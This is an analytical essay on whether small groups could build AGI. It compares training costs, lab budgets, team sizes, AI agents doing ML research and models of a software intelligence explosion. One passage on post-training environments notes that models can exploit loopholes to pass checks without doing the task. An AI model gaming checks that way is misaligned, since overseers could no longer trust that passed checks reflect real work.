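The finished model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, but did worse on some tests of common sense. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have enjoyed using it in 2023 or 2024 but that it is a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and renting that much compute would cost roughly $1 million. The team also relied on a public web dataset and a network design modelled on Meta's Llama 3.

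The participants were hardly hobbyists, since each needed eight B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour according to Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*. Macrocosmos, a competitor, concludes that this requirement excludes almost everyone. Its own model, Orion-100B, has more parameters and splits them across machines, but TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* describes a run on only 48 older chips in five American data centres.

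Ordinary gaming cards did most of the computing to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided the model into seven consecutive stages, so each computer held only one, and compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 computers contributed, and training continued as computers joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system got 63% as much training out of its pooled computing as a conventional H100 cluster would have. This is a considerable feat of engineering, but training a model of this size on 500 billion tokens takes only 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which anyone could rent for about $50,000.

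Pooling computers over the internet helps a group that wants AGI only if it provides more compute than the group could buy. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs done over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest runs of any kind had grown fivefold a year. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can supply enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have done a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Renting that much compute would cost $40 million, a large sum for a small group, but it is only a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

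### What DeepSeek-V3's price left out

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 for $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still took it as the cost of building such a model from scratch.

The quoted figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had been buying for years. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the group had spent more than $500 million on chips. Post-training accounted for only about $10,000 of the total, partly because DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from R1, another of its models, and didn't count R1's cost. DeepSeek-V3 shows that an experienced team with its own cluster can do a well-designed final run cheaply,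 but not that a newcomer with $6 million could have done the same.

### Magic's fiftyfold saving

The strongest recent evidence of what a small company can do comes from Magic, which builds AI for programming. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reports matching the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The run took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of GPT-3's, and cost about $500,000. Magic then trained a model with ten times the compute for about $4 million. This model predicted text better than any base model the public can download. Magic estimates from its scaling laws that matching it with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

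Magic attributes this gain to tens of changes to the network design, the optimizer, the training objective and the data, whose effects multiplied. To test a change, the team trained three models across a hundredfold range of compute. They kept the change only if the fitted curve suggested it would help in a large run. Small groups need this kind of test to recognise a steeper curve.

Data seems to explain a good part of the saving. Magic also measured its efficiency relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro on new research papers in separate subjects:

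| Subject of the papers | Magic's gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 120 times |
| Engineering | 48 times |
| Physics | 29 times |
| Mathematics | 21 times |

The gain is six times as large in computer science, the field closest to Magic's product, as in mathematics, whereas a better learning algorithm should help about equally in every subject. Magic deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sport. A gain of around 20 might therefore be a fairer estimate of what the method would save a group that wanted a general model, though better data could account for some of that too.

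The $4 million also leaves out Magic's earlier spending. Between late 2024 and July 2026, Magic trained three earlier generations of its model with a combined 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, four times as much as the final run. At the final run's price per FLOP, they would have cost about $16 million, not counting small experiments. Magic says that its first attempts to scale up kept failing and that it had to build a stable system before it could scale. By August 2024, when it employed about two dozen people, it had raised roughly $465 million. Magic may well be right that it is the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models, but it is also a well-funded startup.

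### Ripple-65B and Trinity Large

Ricursive Intelligence, a startup that uses AI to design chips, has published a more complete account of its costs. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* puts the cost of developing and training the model at $32 million, including small-scale experiments, debugging, synthetic data and post-training. The final pretraining run covered 12 trillion tokens and took about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or $9 million at the rental rate used so far. If that $9 million estimate is about right, the whole project cost three to four times as much as its largest run. The company doesn't mention salaries in its list of costs. It had raised about $335 million from investors by early 2026.

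Ripple scored 80.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests whether an AI can complete programming tasks by typing commands. That narrowly beat the previous best American model with downloadable parameters, Reflection's Beam, which has 501 billion parameters to Ripple's 65 billion. Ricursive says it spent a tenth as much as Reflection did. But it bases this on reports that Reflection had committed $150 million a month to computing, and that money could pay for much besides Beam.

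Ricursive started from Olmo 3, a fully open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, and eventually reached the same loss on computer code with one-sixteenth of the compute. Part of that gain came from putting much more code into the training data. In two of its experiments, small runs gave misleading results. Changing where the network rescales its values made no difference in small models but helped at 4 billion parameters. A new way of connecting layers helped small models but stopped helping at 4 billion, so the team dropped it. Both differences appeared at a model size that a group with a few million dollars can easily afford.

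Arcee AI had about 30 employees when it released Trinity Large in January 2026. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Arcee has said the whole Trinity family cost about $20 million, and presented Trinity Large as roughly level with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from the year before. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team first trained two smaller models to check the data and the design. Early training runs of Trinity Large were unstable until the team changed how the model distributes work among its parts.

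The project also involved more people than the company's thirty employees. Seven of the report's 23 named authors work for another company, Prime Intellect, and a third company, DatologyAI, contributed its own team. The team borrowed heavily from DeepSeek's published work in designing the model, trained it with the Muon optimizer, and used synthetic text for part of the 17 trillion training tokens.

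### The distance to the best closed models

| Small group's model | Quoted or estimated cost | Larger model it roughly matches | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | $40 | GPT-2 (2019) | 22 simple tests |
| CloverLM | $5,600 to $10,000 | GPT-3 (2020) | Multiple-choice tests |
| Covenant-72B | about $1 million | Llama 2 70B (2023) | Knowledge and reasoning tests |
| Magic's smaller run | $500,000 | DeepSeek V4 Pro base (2026) | Loss on text |
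| Ripple-65B | $32 million | Reflection Beam (2026) | One programming test |

The delay shrinks from seven years to a few months as the budget grows, but none of the models in the third column was the best closed model of 2026. Ricursive compared Ripple only with downloadable American models, leaving out Chinese and closed models.

Equal loss is also a poor guide to equal ability, as Magic's own results show. After a short course of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, the $500,000 model solved 31% of a private set of competition math problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose base model it had matched on loss, solved 65%. DeepSeek presumably spent far more on this stage, so the gap may have little to do with the base models. But somebody has to pay for that stage before a model is useful. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is an even clearer case.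 Its base model predicts written solutions to math problems better than DeepSeek's does (a loss of 0.619 bits per byte against 0.678), yet the finished model solved only 27% of the competition problems.

Loss is an average over all the text, most of which is easy to predict. It can therefore fall because a model gets slightly better at predicting thousands of ordinary words, even if the model gets no better at the one step a proof depends on. In a long task, such as fixing a large program, the model also has to recover from its own mistakes, and predicting other people's text barely tests that ability.

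Magic's $4 million model solved 72% of the same problems, close to Kimi K3's 75%. Claude 5.1 solved 98%, and GPT-6 Astra solved all of them, so the test can't measure its full lead over the other models. None of the small groups' models has done anything comparable to Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis.

In pretraining, the gap between Magic and the large labs is smaller than the gap between their budgets. Magic estimates that its recipe is 31 to 58 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, depending on the kind of text, and that the recipe for Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. If a large lab used a recipe as good as Meta's in a run the size of Grok 4's, it would have 300 times the raw compute of Magic's $4 million run, but only 17 to 33 times the effective compute. Magic could match that with its present recipe in a run costing about $70 million to $130 million, if its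 scaling laws hold that far. A company with a few dozen employees could raise that much. However, the leading labs may have better unpublished recipes, and Magic would still have to pay for post-training.

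## Why have the strongest systems come from very large organisations?

Large organisations have built the strongest AI systems mainly because spending more on the method they all use improves the models, predictably enough that investors keep funding it. Small groups also have good ideas, but a large lab can apply the same idea with a far bigger budget. The success of large organisations is therefore good evidence that leading with today's method takes a lot of money, but much weaker evidence that methods nobody has found yet would too.

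### Authors, staff and spending

Four people wrote the paper on OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018. The GPT-2 paper had 6 authors, the GPT-3 paper had 31, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 credits about 280. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists 3,295. These lists are a rough guide to team size, because each company decides whom to credit. DeepSeek's V3 report lists about 200 authors, and the model came close to the best of its time.

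Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, a short unsigned news item, reports that Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026. Google had about 32,000 when its revenue was similar. Anthropic is therefore small for its revenue, and many of its employees presumably don't train models.

AI companies have increased their spending on computing much faster than any company could increase its staff. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

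Most of a lab's money goes on computing rather than staff. Epoch AI used press reports to break down Anthropic's costs for 2025, which came to about $9.7 billion. Research computing took $4.1 billion and running models for customers took $2.7 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for salaries, data and everything else. In the first half of 2026, the computing bill alone was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that went on research and less than a third on serving customers.

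### Experiments and final runs

Even the largest training runs account for a small part of these budgets. OpenAI reportedly spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates, from what each released model would have cost to train, that only about $500 million of this went to the final runs of those models, most of it for GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, trial runs for the big ones, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose to $9 billion in 2025.

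Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed figures for their research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' published models.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
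|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain. About 40% of its total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model, the share drops to about 12%. The percentages are shares of spending, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle while researchers fix failed jobs.

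A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can see what has worked for them. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Even companies with a few hundred million dollars and every reason to economise spent more than three-quarters of their research computing on something other than the final run. If a small group with $10 million needed to split its budget the same way, it would have only $1 million to $2.3 million for its final run.

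### What the experiments and the staff are for

Many of the experiments test changes that each bring a small gain, and these gains multiply. Suppose a team of five finds one change a month that makes training 1% more efficient. After a year, its gain is 1.01^12, or 13%. Twenty such teams, working on different parts of the system, would find 240 changes and make training about 11 times as efficient (1.01^240). In practice the gain would be smaller, because changes overlap and some don't work together. Magic had a staff of a few dozen and combined tens of changes, so a company doesn't need thousands of people to benefit, but a larger staff can pursue more directions at once.

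Experiments also separate the good ideas from the many bad ones. How much a bigger testing budget helps depends on whether a lab needs one excellent idea or many good ones. Suppose the value of untested ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 200 ideas will then lie about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 200,000 about 4.5. So a thousand times as many tests makes the best idea only about 65% better, measured from the average. But the lab also finds about a thousand times as many ideas above any given threshold, and it can combine them. Extra tests are worth more if a few ideas are far better than a bell curve would predict, as the transformer probably was.

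Post-training takes a lot of human work. Much of post-training now uses environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an online shop or an accounting system, with a task to do and a program that checks the result. People have to build each environment, then close the loopholes that let a model pass the check without doing the task. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A group with $10 million could spend about a hundredth of that, and only if it bought no chips. An AI that could learn a job the way a new employee does would need far fewer environments.

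Large organisations need some of their staff only because their computing clusters are so large. When Meta trained its biggest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults are equally common per chip, a small group's run on 320 H100s would stop about eight times in the same period, which one engineer could handle.

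### Who pays for the next run

A better model brings in customers, whose money helps pay for the next model. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with its $8.9 billion in computing expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from a rate of $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August, as Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI’s most important number*.

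Anthropic's official accounts look much worse. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter and attributes it largely to computing. But revenue that quarter was $17 billion and computing cost under $10 billion, so computing can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is the accounting effect that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and when its valuation rose, it had to record the notes' higher value as a loss. This produced a paper loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year, while the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

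Investors have still paid for much of the growth. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises reported accounts showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion. Google is spending about $200 billion this year on data centres and equipment for AI. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, admitted at a conference that Google's AI revenue can't yet support that spending (鲍, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*). Anthropic has committed to spend more than $895 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030. If revenue stopped growing, the labs might have to cut back, which would narrow the gap between them and small groups.

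### Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 4

Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google DeepMind's best models, scored above the trend on the company's internal index of capability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) attributes this to more computing power and more organisational investment, and finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI was writing most of the company's production code by then, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

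A month later, by contrast, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them in five weeks.

Both accounts can be true, because AI tools may save researchers a lot of work while each further step in capability takes more work than the last, so that progress stays on its old trend. Something similar has happened with computer chips. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, though the pace of doubling had hardly changed. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after three more releases,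 and a company's chief has reasons to make its technology sound impressive.

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

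### How large a lead a small group needs

Everyone can use a published idea, so better methods don't by themselves favour the group with less money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. Smaller companies can copy the leaders, but they can also be copied, especially when they publish their models. Training on a stronger model's outputs might narrow the gap several-fold, but it mainly helps a company catch up. To overtake its richer rivals, a company has to find better methods faster than they do, and they can test more ideas and pay more for researchers.

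For a small group the gap is far more than tenfold. If it has $5 million and the lab has $5 billion, and both divide their budgets in the same way, the group's method must be 1,000 times as efficient as the lab's just to draw level. If the lab's methods improve by a factor of r each year, the group must be ahead by

ln(1,000) / ln(r) years

which is three years at 10 times a year and about six years at 3 times. The group's lead has to be over the methods that the lab actually uses, including those it hasn't published. Magic's fiftyfold saving, measured against a published recipe, is equivalent to a lead of 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.6 years at the slower one.

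The gap is smaller if the lab has to spend much of its budget on experiments. Suppose the lab spends a tenth of its $5 billion on the final run, the same share as OpenAI in 2024, while the group has already found its method and can spend its whole $5 million on one run. The lab's run then has 100 times the budget. To make up the difference, the group would need a lead of two years if algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, or about four years if it improves 3-fold. But this leaves out whatever the group spent on finding the method.

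### When the sum fails

If the group keeps its method secret, the lab can't apply it on a larger budget. Renting a thousand H100s would use up $5 million in about ten weeks, so a group that was ready to train would need to keep its method secret for only a few more months.

Methods have seldom stayed secret for long once people knew what they could do. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, although OpenAI had not explained how it trained the model. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information. In both cases, the rivals already knew that such a system was possible. A group could avoid giving rivals that hint by announcing nothing, but it would have to do without publications, and perhaps without investors who want to see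 results. It would also have to keep its staff. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so a year's pay for even ten replacements at that rate would take $3.5 million of the group's $5 million.

The sum also fails if a larger budget brings little further benefit. Returns already diminish for language models, and nobody knows how quickly they would for a method that doesn't exist yet. Some methods might have much harder limits. If an AI had to learn by handling real objects, for example, a lab could buy more robots, but each would still need a year to gain a year's experience. The lab could pool what its robots learned, but how much that helped would depend on the method.

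Finally, AGI might be a threshold that a group could cross without beating the labs at everything. To be above it while the lab is still below, the group would need a method more than 1,000 times as efficient as the lab's, assuming effective compute measures both methods fairly. This calculation doesn't apply if the lab's method can't cross the threshold on any budget, as Byrnes and LeCun expect of language models. The lab's $5 billion then buys a better language model but not AGI, and the outcome depends on who finds the right idea first and whether $5 million is enough to carry it out.

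### What the record says about other methods

Investors prefer to fund work whose results they can predict. Scaling laws let a lab forecast how much a larger training run will improve its model, while a researcher with an unproven idea can't offer a similar forecast. Investors therefore funded scaling, and the strongest systems came from the organisations with the most money. This would have happened even if a cheaper approach would also have worked. Among companies betting on a new method, those that have disclosed their funding have raised about $4 billion in total, or 2% of what Google is spending this year alone.

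Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win over a better one because it suits the available chips and software. Neural networks were held back for decades, until video games created a market for chips that could run them quickly.

A similar record would have misled people in 2011. The best image-recognition programs at the time relied on features that experts had designed by hand, and most researchers in the field were improving those features. The next year AlexNet, built by two students and their supervisor, made errors on 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. So a tiny group with a different method can overtake a whole field. But no rival was then spending billions of dollars on image recognition, and Google bought the three researchers' company within six months.

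The selection argument has limits, because some alternatives did get money and time. Cyc's staff spent decades entering facts by hand. Japan's government spent about $400 million from 1982 on its Fifth Generation project, which tried to build intelligent computers that reasoned by formal logic. Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech and vision. This record is broader than the last few years of language models, but it is evidence against hand-built systems, not against a simple learning algorithm that a small group could afford to run. Sutton is now looking for such an algorithm with Carmack.

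No small team has built one of the strongest systems, which is a reason to doubt that a cheap method for building AGI exists, but not a very strong one. If AGI needs a huge organisation, large labs were almost certain to be in the lead today. If a cheap method exists, large labs would still be in the lead unless someone had found it. As a rough calculation, suppose someone initially gives a cheap method a 10% probability of existing. If such a method had an 80% chance of remaining undiscovered until now, they should lower their estimate to about 8%. If that chance was only 50%, because so many people have been looking, they should lower it to about 5%.

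### Team size and disruptive research

Research on scientific teams gives some support to the idea that small groups find things that large ones miss. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how disruptive each one was by looking at later citations:

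D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

For a given paper, a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. D is close to 1 if later authors cite the paper without its references. If they nearly always cite both, D is close to −1, and the paper has probably developed existing work.

The typical disruption score was lower for teams of 50 than for people working alone, by 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. Small teams drew more on older and less popular work, while large teams followed up recent successes. Differences in subject explained only a small part of the gap. Most of it appeared when the same person moved between small and large teams, so it isn't only due to which people choose to work alone.

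Critics have since questioned the measure, partly because D depends on how many references a paper lists. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite it with one of its references, and 20 cite only the references. D is then 0.4. If the paper had listed more references, and 20 of the 60 had also cited one of those, D would fall to 0 although the discovery was the same. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli allowed for this and other effects in a 2025 reanalysis, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. They found that the link between team size and disruption was very small, and that above about eight authors larger teams were slightly more disruptive. In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out another flaw: a cited paper whose references are missing from the database always scores 1, because no later paper can be recorded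 as citing those references.

How a team works may matter as much as its size. Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans reported in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022) that teams in which many members help to lead tend to produce more novel work than hierarchical ones. A large lab can set up teams like that. All of these studies also measure team size by the number of authors on a paper, not by the size of their employer. By that measure the transformer paper came from a small team of eight, but they worked at Google and used its chips.

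## Could AI agents take the place of a large team?

AI agents now let a very small group do a large amount of work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to a computer, so it can write code, run it, read the results and try something else. One researcher has used agents to train a competitive model from scratch. But large labs own the best agents, and they have far more chips than a small group does for running agents and their experiments.

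### One researcher and Mirendil-Base

In October 2026 the San Francisco company Mirendil announced Mirendil-Base, a programming model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. Mirendil (2026) says that one researcher, working with agents, pretrained it in three and a half months using less than $10 million of computing. Unlike most quoted training costs, that sum includes the agents' usage, data processing and preliminary experiments as well as the final run, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

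Agents wrote more than 99% of the code. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) adds that the project used no existing pretraining framework. The researcher and the agents built the training software, the network design and the data processing on top of general-purpose libraries, using popular open-source projects as examples. They used only public data, without distillation or synthetic text. The researcher still decided which ideas to pursue, which results to trust and when to intervene. These decisions may matter more than the share of hours spent on them suggests. At Google DeepMind, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

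Mirendil tested Mirendil-Base on code from seven outside projects. Its loss was 0.222, worse than the 0.193 of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but better than that of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Closing the 15% gap with Kimi K3 would take about 16 times the compute if loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.05, as in some measurements on general text. 字母榜 points out that Moonshot had already post-trained Kimi K3, which usually makes a model worse at predicting text, so the real gap is probably wider. The comparison also favours Mirendil-Base because it specialises in code, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model.

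The agents probably saved only a modest amount of money. If they replaced 30 engineers, each paid $350,000 a year, three and a half months of salaries would have cost about $3 million, compared with up to $10 million for computing. For a small group, the larger benefit may be not having to recruit 30 specialists.

Mirendil, however, has more expertise and money than a typical small group. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic in December 2025, and Mehta had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automating AI research. When Mirendil announced the model, it had about 20 employees and had raised about $200 million. It raised another $1 billion in November. 字母榜 doubts that an ordinary engineer could direct agents so well, and so far there is only one such project to judge by.

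Mirendil trained Mirendil-Base from scratch, but the agents that wrote the code very probably ran on other developers' models, since this was the first model the company released. Mirendil expects its own models to help build the next one, which would reduce this dependence. At the time of the announcement, it was training two bigger versions, the larger with at least 2 trillion parameters.

### Autoresearch

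Agents have improved quickly at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce known records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, even with detailed hints. By April 2026, METR had counted four recent records in the contest that contributors credited to AI agents.

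In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that anyone with one suitable chip can use. *AI Agents Auto-Optimize Nanochat LLM Training on One GPU* explains how it works. An agent edits the file that defines the model and its training, trains the model for five minutes, and measures its loss in bits per byte. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen, discards it if not, and then tries another. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or nearly 100 in an eight-hour night, for around $25 of rented computing.

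Karpathy reported that about two days of this on a small model produced around 20 improvements. The improvements also worked in a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is a useful gain for very little human effort. But a program that evaluates every change after five minutes will discard any method that only helps in longer runs.

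### 153 attempts at the speedrun

The largest public test of agents as AI researchers is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, gave 18 models a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents had to train a network with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. They could change the rule that adjusts the parameters, along with related settings such as the starting values. They had no internet access.

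The agents started from a method that takes 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. If an agent gets down to s steps, the share of the gap it has closed is

(3,290 − s) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which is 564/690, or 81.7%. Because results vary by chance, an agent had to train its model eight times with random seeds it could not choose, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859. That threshold leaves about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck.

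| Model | Fewest steps | Share of gap closed | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | No |

These are the best results from 153 runs, with at least three attempts for most models. Two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is within the normal variation between runs. Fable 5's lead is much too large to be explained by this variation. Its best run took 8.7 days on eight H200 chips, which would cost at least $5,000 to rent, plus the charge for using the model. Half of that run's progress came in the first 24 hours.

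None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and the winning ideas resembled published work. The stronger models did better because they ran their experiments more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried old failures after the rest of the method had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful change because of bugs in its own code.

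An earlier experiment shows how much agents can gain from human work. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 knew about the human records and carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using 14,000 H200 hours. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930. In August, without the internet, GPT-5.5 got only to 3,234 steps in a run of about a day. The difference in length makes the comparison unfair, but much of its success in May probably came from building on what people had already found. Prime Intellect also cites a test by the company Intology in which agents with no internet access recovered less than a tenth of five months of human progress.

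Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the contest or from the models. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis suggests that language models can go beyond known methods, at least in mathematics. Agents are already good at combining known methods, which may be enough for a group that wants to reproduce an existing AGI. A group that wants to be first with a much better method needs new ideas, which agents have not yet produced in these tests.

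### Whether labour can replace computing

If agents make research labour cheap, a small group's chances depend on whether more labour can make up for fewer experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the computing available for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. A standard formula for the pace of research is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

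Labour can largely replace computing if σ is above 1, but a shortage of either one holds research back if σ is below 1. If agents multiply a group's labour by 100 while its computing for experiments stays the same, research goes about 30 times as fast when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, it goes just under twice as fast, and even unlimited labour could not more than double the pace.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their simpler model gave 2.58, which would mean labour could replace computing quite easily. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, gave about zero. The answer therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If they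 predict them well, a group with many agents and few chips can make progress, but otherwise the agents will spend much of their time waiting for chips.

The speedrun gives some evidence that better research can substitute for computing. When Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led, so better research gets more out of the same computing. But a speedrun experiment costs very little and gives a clear result within minutes, which is unusual in AI research. Mirendil's experience suggests the opposite. The company says that once agents do the hands-on work, the bottlenecks are computing, data and the judgement of the person in charge.

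If experiments are the bottleneck, AI agents help most where computing power is plentiful. Suppose σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, is 0.5, and a lab has 1,000 times as much computing power for experiments as a small group. If the lab also has 1,000 times the labour the group started with, its research goes 1,000 times as fast as the group's did at the start. Unlimited free agents would only double the group's pace, so the lab would still be 500 times as fast.

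Agents also cost money to run. A group with $10 million can buy far more labour than it could a few years ago, but a lab with $10 billion can buy a thousand times as much. Before agents, a lab's advantage in staff was smaller than its advantage in money, because there are only so many good researchers to hire. As agents take over the work, the gap in labour could grow to match the gap in money.

METR has proposed comparing human and agent labour by an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents, counting spending on wages, agent usage and experiments. Below that budget, a group gets more progress for its money from agents. As the horizon rises, a group could go from using agents mainly for cheap, early improvements to leaving whole projects to them.

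### Could research speed itself up?

Agents could also improve the methods that future agents run on, and this might set off a software intelligence explosion. That depends on a parameter called r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research each month. Suppose also that the first doubling of total research takes a year. The next doubling needs twice as much work.

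- If r is 1, efficiency has doubled, so the next doubling of total research also takes a year, and progress continues at a steady rate.
- If r is 2, efficiency has quadrupled. The next doubling takes six months and the one after that three, and progress accelerates until it meets some limit.
- If r is 0.5, efficiency has grown only 1.4-fold. The next doubling takes 1.4 years and the one after that two years, so progress slows down.

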